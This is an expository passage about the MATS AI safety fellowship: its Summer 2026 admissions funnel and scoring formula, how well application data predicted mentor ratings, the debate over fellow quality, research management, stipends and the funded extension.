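The most detailed figures come from *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned analysis dated 10 May 2026. Whoever wrote it had MATS's application records and mentor ratings, and meant the results to guide selection for Autumn 2026. Its technical notes mention a configuration file for Anthropic's Claude, so an AI system probably did some of the work. Its written summaries sometimes disagree with its tables, which are safer to rely on.

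One part of it, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, gives this count for Summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got an interview, work test or ranking from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

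Elsewhere, the analysis gives round numbers of about 600 people reaching the mentors and about 120 offers. The 600 probably refers to the Empirical track, which has 638 people in the table by track. About one in six people who reached the mentors received an offer. The other 63 people whom streams ranked went on a waiting list.

The 5.7% offer rate may not be comparable with the previous year's 4.3%, because MATS shortened the first form for Summer 2026 to one or two hours, and 126 is the number of offers, some of which applicants may have declined. Among the tracks at that time, Empirical had the highest offer rate, at 6.4%, compared with 5.2% for Theory and 2.2% for Compute Infrastructure. Applicants could choose several tracks, so these groups overlap.

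### How the Summer 2026 score worked

Summer 2026 was the first cohort for which MATS reviewed all applications centrally. A language model first removed people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then graded the remaining applications against written criteria. For the Empirical track, MATS combined the grades into one score:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

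technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

An applicant's research-skills score is multiplied by 1.0 if their research experience matches the chosen streams directly, 0.85 if it comes from an adjacent area and 0.60 if it is distant. The real scores run from 0 to 4, but this example uses a scale of 100 to make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose an applicant has 80 for research skills, 70 for machine-learning engineering, 60 for software engineering, 50 for mathematics and 70 for soft skills. The weighted engineering and mathematics scores add up to a technical execution score of 35 + 18 + 10 = 63. With direct relevance, the weighted scores for research skills, technical execution and soft skills give a total of 40 + 22.05 + 10.5 = 72.55. With adjacent relevance, research skills count as 68 instead of 80, and the total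 falls to 66.55. With distant relevance, they count as 48, and the total falls to 56.55.

This applicant loses 16 points for having distant rather than direct relevance, and gains fewer than 10 from software engineering and mathematics combined. The rule therefore puts people changing fields, a group MATS says it wants to attract, at a large disadvantage.

MATS chose the weights by judgment. *Are the composite weights right?*, another part of the analysis, used a statistical model to find the weights that best predicted which applicants the streams would rank. Research skills received 57% of the weight and mathematics 23%, up from 7%. Machine-learning engineering received none, perhaps because it overlaps with the other technical grades. The new weights predicted rankings only slightly better than the old ones, and the sample included only 65 people whom streams had ranked.

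### Does the score find the people mentors want?

The analysis uses a statistic called the AUC to measure how well the composite score predicts stream rankings. Here the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 among all Empirical applicants. Much of that is automatic, because most applicants with low scores never reached a mentor who could rank them. Among applicants who did reach one, the AUC was 0.68, which is clearly better than chance but leaves most of the decision to mentors.

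Even 0.68 may be slightly too high, because some mentors may have seen the score and followed it. The analysis recommends making the score a firm minimum for the mentors' stage, "not just informational", which suggests that mentors could already see it.

A single score also has to serve mentors who look for different skills. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* summarizes an analysis in which interpretability streams favored research skills and mathematics, while control and oversight streams favored software engineering and soft skills. It suggests giving mentors a separate advisory score for each group of streams.

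MATS also gave 393 of the Empirical applicants a test of research taste, which asked them to judge an imaginary research direction. The test predicted rankings about as well as the score did. The correlation between the two was only 0.03, so they seem to measure different things. Streams ranked 47% of the people in the test's top grade and 12% of those in the bottom one. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that streams ranked only three of another 24 people, whom MATS suspected of misusing AI tools, although their average mark was nearly the same as the top grade's.

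### Do application data predict good work?

A mentor's ranking is only a guess about how an applicant will perform. At the end of the program, mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The analysis compares these ratings with what MATS knew about the fellows when they applied. It excludes Summer 2026 because that program had not finished.

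| Cohort | Coding test: AUC for admission | Coding test: correlation with mentor rating | R² of application data for mentor rating | Mean mentor rating out of 10 | Fellows rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0, Summer 2024 | – | – | – | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7.0, Winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8.0, Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 0.34 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9.0, Winter 2026 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 0.26 | 7.52 | 40% |

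The contrast is sharpest for the coding test, from the company CodeSignal. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* finds that applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, but their mentors did not rate them higher afterwards. Each cohort has only 57 to 71 fellows, so no single correlation is precise. Roughly pooling all three cohorts puts the correlation between about −0.23 and +0.05, so a strong positive link between test scores and mentor ratings is unlikely among admitted fellows.

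The test may still be useful for choosing among applicants. MATS rates only the people it admits, and an applicant with a weak coding score usually needs another strength to get in. The weak coders among fellows may therefore be exceptional in other ways, which would hide a link that exists in the whole applicant pool. The analysis nevertheless recommended that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. MATS still gives Empirical applicants a coding test for Winter 2027, though it may not be the same one.

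R² is the share of the variation in ratings that a statistical model accounts for. The summary of the analysis puts it at "at most ~25%" for all the application data together, and *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports less than 25%. But the table on that same page lists 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26 for the three cohorts, so two of them exceed the stated maximum. The true figures for the later two cohorts are probably lower than the table shows, because the models use several measures to explain the ratings of only 55 to 67 fellows and so fit some of the noise.

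Application data explain little of the variation in mentors' ratings, for at least two reasons apart from poor selection. The fellows in the data are alike because they all passed the same filter, and the ratings are rough. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* shows that one overall impression accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in the four scores, so a mentor who thinks well of a fellow's research tends to give higher scores for everything else too. The most consistent predictor was a reviewer's grade for the applicant's publication record. According to *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, it was related both to mentors' ratings and to whether fellows later published.

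### Habryka, Kidd and the wrong applicants

In November 2025, Kidd and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there about whether this selection process still finds the right people. Kidd had dismissed the fear that growth would dilute the field, writing in a post that programs like MATS could keep their standards high. Habryka replied that standards are hard to keep once a place in a program is desirable. People who want the status learn to look like good candidates, and every signal that selectors use becomes less reliable. He compared this to what economists call a market for "lemons", where buyers cannot tell bad used cars from good ones.

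Kidd answered that the bar at MATS had risen in every program for four years. Habryka thought it obvious that the median fellow had been getting worse, and said that about half could not explain at the end of the program why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd denied this, citing the falling acceptance rate and saying that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had "consistently increased".

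Habryka rightly rejected the acceptance rate as evidence, since his own theory also predicts a flood of applicants. His main argument was that machine learning jobs at the large AI companies are among the best paid and most prestigious in the world, so a program that leads to them will attract people who want those jobs, whether or not they care about the danger from AI. He suspected that ratings had risen because MATS had taken on more mentors who wanted little besides machine learning skill. Kidd largely agreed about the mentors. He said they increasingly valued research ability over knowledge of AI safety strategy, and he considered this a good thing.

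Someone who had attended both the Summer 2023 and Summer 2025 cohorts gave a more moderate view. They thought quality had slipped slightly, though the earlier cohort also had more very weak fellows. They agreed that some recent fellows had hardly thought about existential risk, but said most were very concerned about it. Another commenter suggested, without assuming bad motives, that the people who had cared about AI safety for years applied first, so each new cohort draws on those who remain.

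The mentor ratings give Kidd little support. He was writing before the Winter 2026 cohort began, and over the three previous cohorts the mean rose from 7.20 to 7.34, then fell to 7.16. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* concludes that ratings were stable from MATS 6.0 to MATS 9.0. That is fair overall, although the Winter 2026 cohort had the highest mean and the largest share of high ratings. Kidd may have had earlier cohorts in mind, or only the technical scores, which the analysis does not average separately by cohort. Rising coding scores would also be weak evidence for his claim, since higher coding scores did not go with better ratings.

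The same figures do not show the decline that Habryka described. One detail does fit his worry. In all three cohorts with data, fellows with higher coding marks received slightly lower ratings for commitment to the mission (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). But the admissions filter alone could produce this pattern if weaker coders got in because of their commitment. Habryka asked for ratings broken down by mentor, which would show whether the same mentor now rates fellows higher or lower than before. The analysis gives only cohort averages, and the mentors changed between cohorts.

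## What fellows do during the research phase

Fellows in 2026 begin research in the first week and work on it full time for 10 to 12 weeks, or 400 to 480 hours. In the winter of 2022–23, fellows first did six weeks of online training, which included a research sprint and took 10 to 20 hours a week. SERI then chose some of them to spend eight weeks in Berkeley, working 40 hours a week. The two parts together took 380 to 440 hours, so the program takes about as much time as before, but fellows now spend it on their projects.

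### Why the online training disappeared

In the summer of 2023, the online stage centered on Alignment 201, a course from AI Safety Fundamentals. Small groups met four times with a teaching assistant. MATS found that about a quarter of fellows attended no meetings and only about 15% attended all four. It thought this was because many mentors had assigned their own reading, and some had told fellows to make Alignment 201 a low priority. Fellows rated the course 6.8 out of 10 on average. Its net promoter score, which is the percentage of people who give 9 or 10 minus the percentage who give 6 or less, was −18, compared with +69 for the research phase that followed.

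For the winter of 2023–24, MATS replaced the Alignment 201 course with seven weekly discussions during the research phase. MATS said the course had to suit people who studied remotely and part time, with little help and very different backgrounds, and that fellows who lived and worked together in Berkeley did not need those compromises. The discussions covered questions such as how human-level AI might arise, how hard alignment is and which government measures would reduce the risk from AI.

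Attendance remained a problem. The median fellow went to four of the seven discussions, and more than half of those surveyed would have preferred fewer. Some found the material too basic, and another said that reading and discussion together took about half a day, which was hard to spare as deadlines approached. MATS decided to hold more of the sessions early in the next program and to let fellows opt in.

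Nanda kept his training phase because he uses it to choose his fellows, and MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed a separate stipend for it. The other streams no longer require an introduction to the field. The lack of one matters more now than it did in 2023, because MATS has stopped asking for previous experience in AI safety. New fellows have to learn the background from their mentors, their peers and optional events. That might help explain Habryka's complaint that many fellows finish unable to say why AI could threaten human survival, but nobody has tested the connection.

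### Terms of participation

MATS pays for fellows' travel, housing and meals. The stipend and the computing budget have changed several times. The table's weekly figures for 2026 and 2027 are based on a four-week month, which MATS also used when it equated $30 an hour with $4,800 a month. A dash marks a figure missing from the published record.

| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Stipend per week | Computing budget per week |
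|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 8 weeks | $16,000, plus $6,000 for the online training | $2,000 | – |
| Summer 2023 | 8 weeks | $40 an hour | $1,600 | – |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 weeks | $30 an hour | $1,200 | – |
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $1,250 | $1,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $1,250 | $2,000 |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | $1,600 | Up to $2,000, or $4,000 in technical tracks |

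MATS cut the stipend in 2023 after asking alumni what they would have accepted. On average they would have come for $2,160 a month, and 35% would have come for nothing. The new rate would have satisfied 85% of them, and the saving paid for about 18 more fellows. MATS recognized that a survey of alumni leaves out anyone the stipend had already deterred, and it had heard of one person who did not apply for that reason. For Winter 2027, MATS has raised the stipend back to the equivalent of $40 an hour, though inflation means this buys less than it did in 2023. The computing budget has grown much faster, and fellows in technical tracks can now spend up to four times as much per week as MATS offered in Summer 2026.

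Fellows normally commit 40 hours a week. MATS sometimes accepts 20 hours from exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities, but not if they need a J1 visa, the American exchange visa that MATS provides. In 2022, fellows from abroad had to use a business visa or the visa waiver program, which allows a stay of at most 90 days. People who cannot get an American visa may be able to work from the London office, but MATS does not help with British visas, so they need another way to enter the country.

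MATS allows remote participation case by case, depending mainly on the mentor. Ten of the 60 fellows in Summer 2023 were remote, as were five of the 63 the following winter. Remote fellows that winter reported smaller gains in professional contacts than in-person fellows did.

Most fellows work and eat together, and many also live together. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS used Lighthaven, a renovated inn in Berkeley, as both office and housing, and worried that fellows would overwork. Of the 56 fellows who answered a question about this at the end, 44 thought they had worked the right amount, eight too much and four too little. Two mentors were less happy with the building, including one who had to meet fellows on a couch in a public area because there were too few meeting rooms.

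### The weekly routine

In the first weeks, fellows settle on a project with their mentor, through a process that varies by stream. After that, they meet weekly with their mentor and with their research manager. According to *What I like about MATS and research management*, a post by a research manager in the London office, the default mentor meeting lasts 30 minutes, half the weekly hour that MATS promises, and covers only the past week's research and the tasks for the coming week.

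Alongside these meetings, MATS organizes seminars by outside researchers, workshops on research skills, and weekly sessions of short, informal talks by fellows. It held 23 seminars in the summer of 2023 and concluded that this was too many for the number of people who came. The constant announcements also made important ones easy to miss, and at least once many fellows did not know that a deadline was close. MATS reduced the number to 12 the following winter. Fellows rated those seminars 6.8 out of 10 on average, where 10 meant that a talk had significantly changed their research interests or priorities.

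*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* argued that MATS fellows need direct teaching in research methods because they have only a few months, while university students absorb good methods from their supervisors over several years. Its writer found only two relevant events in the seminar list for the winter of 2022–23, a debate about interpretability and a session on technical writing. MATS replied that it had also taught research strategy that winter in workshops and one-to-one sessions, which outsiders could not see. The writer accepted that MATS was already doing most of what the letter recommended. The workshops have continued, and in 2023–24 they covered turning an idea into a concrete project, theories of change, burnout and tools for experiments on language models.

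### The research plan and the symposium

Each fellow submits a research plan, one of two formal milestones, about halfway through the phase. In the winter of 2023–24, ten alumni graded the plans out of 100, with up to 20 points for the description of the threat the research addressed, 40 for the case that the research would reduce it, and 40 for the planned activities and results. The median score was 76.

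MATS wanted the plans to teach strategic thinking, to help decide who would get an extension, and to serve as drafts for grant applications. The evidence is strongest for the last purpose. Many fellows reused their plans in applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, and Thomas Larsen, a former fellow who had become a grantmaker there, ran a workshop on how the fund made decisions. At the start of the program, 69% of fellows were unconfident about writing a grant proposal. By the end, 82% were confident. The fund accepted 30 of the 42 who applied for money to continue their research. Some of that success probably came from the workshop and the fund's familiarity with MATS rather than from the plans.

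Fellows also complain about the time the milestones take. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one wrote that the proposal and a five-minute talk "took quite a bit of time away from research." In the summer of 2023, some mentors told their fellows to put their research ahead of the plan. Other fellows neglected the plan because they already had funding or did not want an extension. The concern about lost research time was reasonable, since 75% of fellows that summer still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a research career when the program ended.

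The grades are also a poor guide to how well a fellow is doing. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, from the same May 2026 analysis as the admissions figures, compares the grades with mentors' ratings and with whether fellows later published.

| Cohort | Fellows compared with mentor ratings | Correlation with mentor rating | Correlation with publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0, Winter 2024–25 | 72 | +0.23 | +0.08 |
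| 8.0, Summer 2025 | 98 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| 9.0, Winter 2026 | 86 | +0.06 | +0.04 |

Averaged over the three cohorts, the correlation with mentor ratings is only about 0.13, and the apparent decline could easily be due to chance. The correlations with publishing are practically zero. Graders may be measuring something mentors do not, such as whether the project would make AI safer. The analysis recommends keeping the plan because it makes fellows think their project through, but not using it as a substitute for mentors' judgment. However, MATS (2026) wrote in its guide for Summer 2026 applicants that extension decisions depend on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones, in which fellows and reviewers do not know each other's identities.

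The program ends with a symposium for the cohort and local AI safety researchers. In the winter of 2023–24, it lasted two days, and fellows gave ten-minute talks. The audience graded each talk on what the fellow had done (50 points), why it mattered (30 points) and style (20 points). The average score was 86, and the average talk received 15 sets of marks. Fellows could practice at weekly short talks and at a "PowerPoint Karaoke" evening, where they presented someone else's slides. MATS now asks for a poster instead of a talk. It does not explain why, but cohort size is a likely reason, because 100 ten-minute talks would take almost 17 hours.

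### What a research manager does

The Scholar Support coaching that came before research management was optional. Of the 60 fellows in Summer 2023, 49 booked at least one meeting. Those 49 spent an average of 3.4 hours with their coach over the program, and ten fellows accounted for half of all the hours. The coaches did not normally talk to mentors. Two fellows with the same mentor could also have different coaches, which made it hard to notice when both had the same problem.

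In autumn 2023, MATS tried having a staff member meet weekly with each extension fellow who was working with Ethan Perez. The staff member asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing the fellow needed and whether they had feedback for Perez, then sent Perez a summary each week. Perez said these notes gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. MATS called the new role research manager and introduced it for most of the next cohort.

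In *About my Job*, a research manager who worked in London in 2025, mostly with fellows on the extension, describes meeting each fellow for half an hour every week and doing about an hour of other work per fellow. In the meeting, they discuss progress and well-being, look for weaknesses in planned experiments, set goals and prepare for the next conversation with the mentor. The other work consists of commenting on drafts, helping with job and grant applications, solving problems with computing or expenses, and writing notes for the mentor. The manager says that deep technical knowledge is often unnecessary, because a manager can help with priorities and collaboration without knowing much about the subject. The manager found giving criticism harder than giving encouragement, and warns that too much support and too little criticism early on can lead a fellow to spend time on experiments that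 reveal nothing.

*What I like about MATS and research management* describes an even wider role for the manager, covering everything outside the research, from conflicts between people to sleep. Its writer likes the job but thinks that most or all staff fall short of MATS's stated values, such as reasoning openly and focusing on impact, and that it gives them too little incentive to follow those values.

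In the winter of 2023–24, 40% of mentors who had a research manager suggested that managers should know more about research. MATS said it would weigh research experience heavily in hiring. Its current job advertisement, *Research Manager* (2026), asks for two to five years of experience in one or more of six areas, including technical research, project management and mentoring, so a successful candidate might never have done research. Managers can specialize in theory, engineering, management or communication. The engineering specialists fill a gap MATS noticed in 2023, when coaches did not debug code and mentors did so only sometimes.

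### Keeping support apart from evaluation

Kidd explained the principle behind the original coaching service in *Air-gapping evaluation and support* (December 2022). He argued that evaluators, such as employers and grantmakers, look for flaws, while supporters, such as counselors, can help only if people reveal them. Someone with a drug problem, for example, may avoid treatment if their employer could hear about it. Kidd thought that evaluators' promises not to hold such things against anyone were hard to enforce convincingly. He therefore recommended giving the two jobs to different people, limiting what information passes between them and telling everyone about the limits. He named the community health team of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which handles personal problems and conflicts in the effective altruism movement, as an example of good practice. A commenter replied that this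 team did not keep the two roles apart.

A mentor's opinion affects whether a MATS fellow can stay on, so coaches kept what fellows told them from mentors. After the summer of 2023, MATS decided that this confidentiality was too strict, because mentors would benefit from knowing how their fellows were doing and coaches needed to know what the mentors wanted. MATS planned to send mentors summaries with the fellows' consent.

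Research managers now fill both of the roles that Kidd distinguished. *About my Job* describes removing anything sensitive from the notes before they go to the mentor, but the fellow has to trust the manager to decide what is sensitive. One mentor in the winter of 2023–24 liked having a research manager as a check on anything the fellow did not say directly, but Kidd expected this kind of reporting to make people hold back. There is some evidence that fellows did confide in their managers. One said the main benefit was "having someone I can safely talk with" about dilemmas and confusions. MATS has not published a survey of what fellows keep from their managers.

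Other parts of the program follow the principle more closely. Research managers help fellows write their plans, but alumni graded them in 2023–24. Fellows can also take personal problems to a community manager outside the mentoring relationship. In the winter of 2023–24, 67% of fellows met the community manager just once, and the median fellow gained no productive hours from it. A few fellows, including some who were close to burnout, met the manager often and benefited a great deal. Several others said they were glad to know that help was available.

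### What research management is worth

MATS measured the value of the coaching in Summer 2023 and of research management the following winter. It asked fellows and mentors what size of grant they would have valued as much as all the meetings, and how many productive hours they had gained. The respondent counts marked "about" in the table are the reported totals divided by the averages.

| | Fellows on coaching, Summer 2023 | Fellows on research management, Winter 2023–24 | Mentors on research management, Winter 2023–24 |
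|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | About 30 | 56 | About 15 |
| Likelihood of recommending it | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.7 out of 10 |
| Equivalent grant, median | $750 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Equivalent grant, average | $3,705 | $1,711 | $5,900 |
| Productive hours gained, median | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Extra work accomplished, median | – | 10% | 10% |

The averages depend heavily on a few people, so the medians are a better guide. One fellow in Summer 2023 valued the coaching at $40,000 and confirmed that this was not a typo. If about 30 people answered, that one answer makes up more than a third of the total.

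The median fellow reported gaining ten productive hours, which is 2.5% of a 400-hour program, but also reported accomplishing 10% more. Research managers may account for the difference by helping fellows use their existing hours better, for example by steering them away from a bad experiment. Fellows may also have found the questions hard to answer, and the round 10% looks like a guess.

In total, fellows and mentors valued research management that winter at about $184,000. That would pay for five to seven research managers for ten weeks, at $25,000 to $35,000 each based on the Berkeley salaries MATS now advertises. The true value may be lower, because stating a figure in a survey is easier than giving up a real grant.

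MATS also asked whether mentors could have done the managers' job. All the mentors who answered said they could have provided some of the value, but 57% thought they would probably not have spent the time. Only 7% of fellows thought their mentor would have done the job and done it better. Complaints came mainly from people who needed little help or whose manager lacked information. An experienced researcher who worked alone saw little use in the meetings, and a mentor said the manager could not answer the fellow's questions about applying for an extension.

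### Which parts of the program fellows value

Fellows rate the program highly overall. When asked how likely they were to recommend it, they gave an average score of 8.9 out of 10 in Summer 2023 and 9.2 the following winter. MATS's January 2026 guide reports an average of 9.4 and a median of 10 for its latest cohort, but does not give the number of respondents.

The median fellow in winter 2023–24 said that mentorship and the office each provided a significant portion of the value of MATS, while research management, seminars, workshops, strategy discussions and outside contacts each provided a small portion. In the 2024 alumni survey, which covered cohorts from before MATS had research managers, respondents rated peers slightly higher than mentors, and 63% of them had met a research collaborator through the program.

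How much of the program's value comes from the mentor seems to depend on the fellow's background. In summer 2023, 61% said at least half the value of MATS came from their mentor. Fellows who would otherwise have worked at an alignment organization credited their mentor with more of the value. MATS suggested that these fellows already had contacts in the field and so gained less from the community around them. Fellows who credited their mentor with less tended to report more benefit from coaching. These patterns come from at most 60 people, and MATS did not publish how large the differences were.

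Fellows in the winter of 2023–24 also rated their own skills out of 10 at the beginning and end. The average rating rose most for knowledge of other organizations' research agendas (1.93 points), followed by technical skill (1.53), research taste (1.35), and understanding how their work could reduce risk (1.25). Fellows gave little credit to the seminars and discussions meant to teach them about other agendas, and the gain in that knowledge was 1.75 in Summer 2023, when MATS held almost twice as many seminars. Fellows probably learned much of this from one another. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the same people would have improved elsewhere.

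In the newest published survey, from the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni what had helped their careers and analyzed 106 of the 123 responses. Alumni most often named better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Only 13 named one-to-one support from MATS staff. According to the written summary, alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, but this is true only if the counts for résumé, connections and references are added together. Alumni chose whether to respond, and those who did were probably more successful and more involved than the rest. The low count for staff support may understate what research managers contribute, because a manager who keeps a project on course may deserve some of the credit for the skills and the reference.

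## The funded extension and the longer residency

Few fellows finish a research project in ten or twelve weeks. In 2024, almost all of those who stayed on told MATS that they had only just gained momentum and were still far from publishable results. Their research phase had ended in mid-March, and the deadline for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, was 22 May. Without further support, they would have had to finish the experiments and write the paper unpaid, or in the evenings after work at a new job.

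An unfinished project also makes it harder to find work. Rocket and colleagues found that more fellows named their publication record as a career obstacle at the end of the summer 2023 program than at the start, although most other obstacles had become less common. Fellows may simply have learned how much employers care about papers. Some mentors help fellows finish their papers. Fellows in the Anthropic stream often receive funding and mentorship after the program to complete their project, which usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author.

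### Terms for fellows who stay on

The extension lasts 6 to 12 months and starts about two weeks after the research phase ends. Admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and the blind review of the fellow's milestones. MATS has accepted roughly 80% of extension applicants in recent cohorts. Fellows can work in Berkeley, in London or remotely.

Fellows from the Winter 2027 cohort who get an extension will receive $7,680 a month and continued computing support, according to MATS. That is 20% more than the research phase's $6,400 a month and comes to $92,160 over a full year. The increase may partly replace housing and meals, which MATS lists among the benefits of the research phase but not of the extension.

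An 80% acceptance rate overstates the share of fellows who stay on, because many never apply. In summer 2023, 33 of 60 fellows applied and MATS accepted 25 (76% of applicants, but 42% of the cohort). The following winter, 50 of 63 applied and MATS accepted 36 (72% of applicants and 57% of the cohort). Some of those who didn't apply had jobs or degrees to return to. Fellows whose mentors won't endorse them also have little reason to apply, so mentors probably do much of the selection before the application stage.

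### From two months to a year

In its 2022 call, SERI offered to keep funding promising fellows after their two months in Berkeley if their mentors agreed. For the following winter, SERI MATS (2022) advertised possible two-month extensions in Berkeley or London. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted $457,380 to Conjecture, a London AI safety company, for the London site's office space and operations support (*Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*, 2022). It added $245,000 for the third cohort's extension (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

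London allowed longer stays because fellows could get permission to do independent research in Britain for up to six months, twice the usual limit for foreign visitors to the United States. From September 2023, the main base for the extension was the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), the shared office that Kidd and Smith had helped found. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues also noted in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* that large AI companies had offices in the city and that many researchers could not or would not move to California. They hoped the office would help the many strong fellows who finished MATS but struggled to get one of the few safety jobs available.

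In those years, the extension gave fellows research management, some mentoring and access to an office, but they had to find their own income. MATS (2023) told applicants for the winter 2023–24 cohort that extension decisions would depend largely on the mentor's endorsement and on outside funding, which usually came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. MATS valued these grants as an independent opinion of the research, but a fellow whose grant application failed could lose the extension too. An extension place now includes a stipend, so a fellow needs only one approval. MATS no longer gets the funder's opinion, though the blind review may partly replace it.

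The extension also became longer. MATS offered two to four months to the summer 2024 cohort and 6 to 12 months a year later. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $709,567 to AI Safety Support, a charity that had paid MATS stipends. According to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024), the grant would let up to ten mentors and fellows continue their research. For ten people, that is about $71,000 each, which suggests that MATS was already planning for longer stays.

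| Cohort | Length of extension | Applicants accepted | Where fellows worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 2 months | – | Berkeley or London |
| Summer 2023 | 4 months | 25 of 33 | 16 in London, 2 in Berkeley, 7 remotely |
| Winter 2023–24 | 4 months | 36 of 50 | About 16 in London, 4 in Berkeley, 16 remotely |
| Summer 2024 | 2 to 4 months | – | Berkeley or London |
| Summer 2025 onward | 6 to 12 months | Roughly 80% | Berkeley, London or remotely |

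### The spring 2024 extension

MATS has written in most detail about extension 5.1, which followed the winter 2023–24 cohort and ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024. MATS had expected about 20 of the 36 fellows to work at LISA, but only about 16 did. Nearly half the group worked remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons. Of those who signed up for LISA, 58% came regularly, 25% less often and 17% hardly ever.

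The evidence comes from a survey at the end of the extension, answered by 16 fellows, most of whom had worked in London, and from surveys and interviews with 18 fellows about five months later. The career figures therefore cover half the group, and fellows who were struggling may have been less willing to answer.

About 75% of the fellows finished their research and released it as a paper, a blog post or code. MATS is inconsistent about how many had a peer-reviewed paper, giving 57% of those who released something (about 15 people) in its summary and 57% of the whole group (about 20) in its main text. Either number is high, given that most of the fellows were far from a publishable result in March. There are no figures for the 14 applicants who did not get an extension, so it is unclear how many fellows would have published without one.

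None of the fellows left early. Equal numbers fell short of their own goals, met them and exceeded them. One fellow, Sara Price, thought the extension was "actually the most valuable part of MATS" because it left more time to explore independently and to work with people from other streams. Another co-founded Decode Research, a new AI safety organization.

Joining an existing organization was the first or second choice of almost all the fellows who answered the first survey. Their median confidence in their plans was 6.5 out of 10. At least 60% worried about their technical readiness, and some noted that leading AI companies asked for three to five years of engineering experience. A few wondered whether their most realistic option was to do MATS again.

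Five months later, MATS compared these plans with the outcomes it had data on. It found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models) and had done so. Several had tried and failed, and at least one fellow who had hoped to join one was unemployed. One person had joined a frontier lab, but in a technical job that did not involve safety. This was disappointing, since a frontier lab was a common first choice and MATS had arranged a visit to Google DeepMind's London office. But the finding covers at most 18 people, and five months is a short time to find such a job, so some may have succeeded later.

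Other plans worked out better. Two fellows started or continued a PhD as they had hoped. One found a job at a safety organization and said it "probably only happened because of MATS."

Of the 18 respondents, 11 were working full time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work and three had no job. Six were independent researchers and four were doing PhDs. MATS's summary lists 6% of respondents, or one person, at technical safety organizations, but the main text lists about 17%, or three people, at established organizations. The categories add up to 18 if three people were at established organizations, counting the founder, one person building skills in industry outside AI safety and the three people without jobs.

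MATS called the three unemployed alumni "a partial failure of our offboarding processes." It thought some had no backup plan, some found it hard to move from a supervised program to a job in industry, and some lacked the necessary skills or experience. It planned to identify such fellows earlier, coach them throughout the extension and help them prepare job applications. MATS also acknowledged that there were fewer safety jobs than researchers who wanted them, a shortage that coaching cannot fix.

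Fellows usually met their mentors less often during the extension and had to run their projects more independently. Largely for this reason, MATS concluded that research managers were more useful in the extension than in the main program. It based this on interviews and comments, and did not estimate the productive hours gained, though it had done so for the research phase. The London team had grown to two full-time managers, who helped fellows prepare conference papers in addition to holding their usual weekly meetings.

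Junior fellows who had never worked with a manager were often unsure what to ask for, and MATS thought managers should be more direct with them. Managers could also have saved some new fellows several weeks by introducing them to an earlier fellow whose research they were extending.

Most fellows enjoyed their freedom, but it left some of them isolated. They suggested optional deadlines, group discussions and more contact for people working remotely. They also advised future fellows to find collaborators early and to agree with their mentors on how much support to expect.

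### What later extensions show

MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 allows a rough comparison between fellows who stayed on and fellows who did not. It groups people by the most recent phase they attended. The table shows the share of each group that reported any publication after MATS, with the share that reported a paper at a leading conference in brackets.

| Cohort | Research phase only | Research phase and extension |
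|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 64% (36%) of 11 people | 83% (50%) of 12 people |
| Winter 2024–25 | 70% (30%) of 10 people | 75% (30%) of 20 people |
| Summer 2025 | 40% (13%) of 15 people | 33% (22%) of 18 people |

Across the first two cohorts, 25 of the 32 extension fellows had published (78%), compared with 14 of the 21 others (67%). That gap could easily be due to chance. Mentors had also endorsed the extension fellows, who might have published more even without the extra time. The Summer 2025 figures came too early to be useful, because the research phase ended in late August and the extension had barely begun when MATS ran the survey.

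The same survey appears to contradict the 2024 finding about frontier labs, but its figures cannot show how many people worked at them. Its "frontier lab" column contains 67% to 100% of the extension fellows in each cohort, including all four respondents from spring 2024. Between 90% and 100% of the same people also appear in the column for AI safety organizations, and MATS defines neither column. MATS recommends treating the survey's results as an upper limit.

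The longer extension may have helped fellows find jobs, since they now have 6 to 12 months instead of four to look while MATS still pays them.

### The MATS Residency

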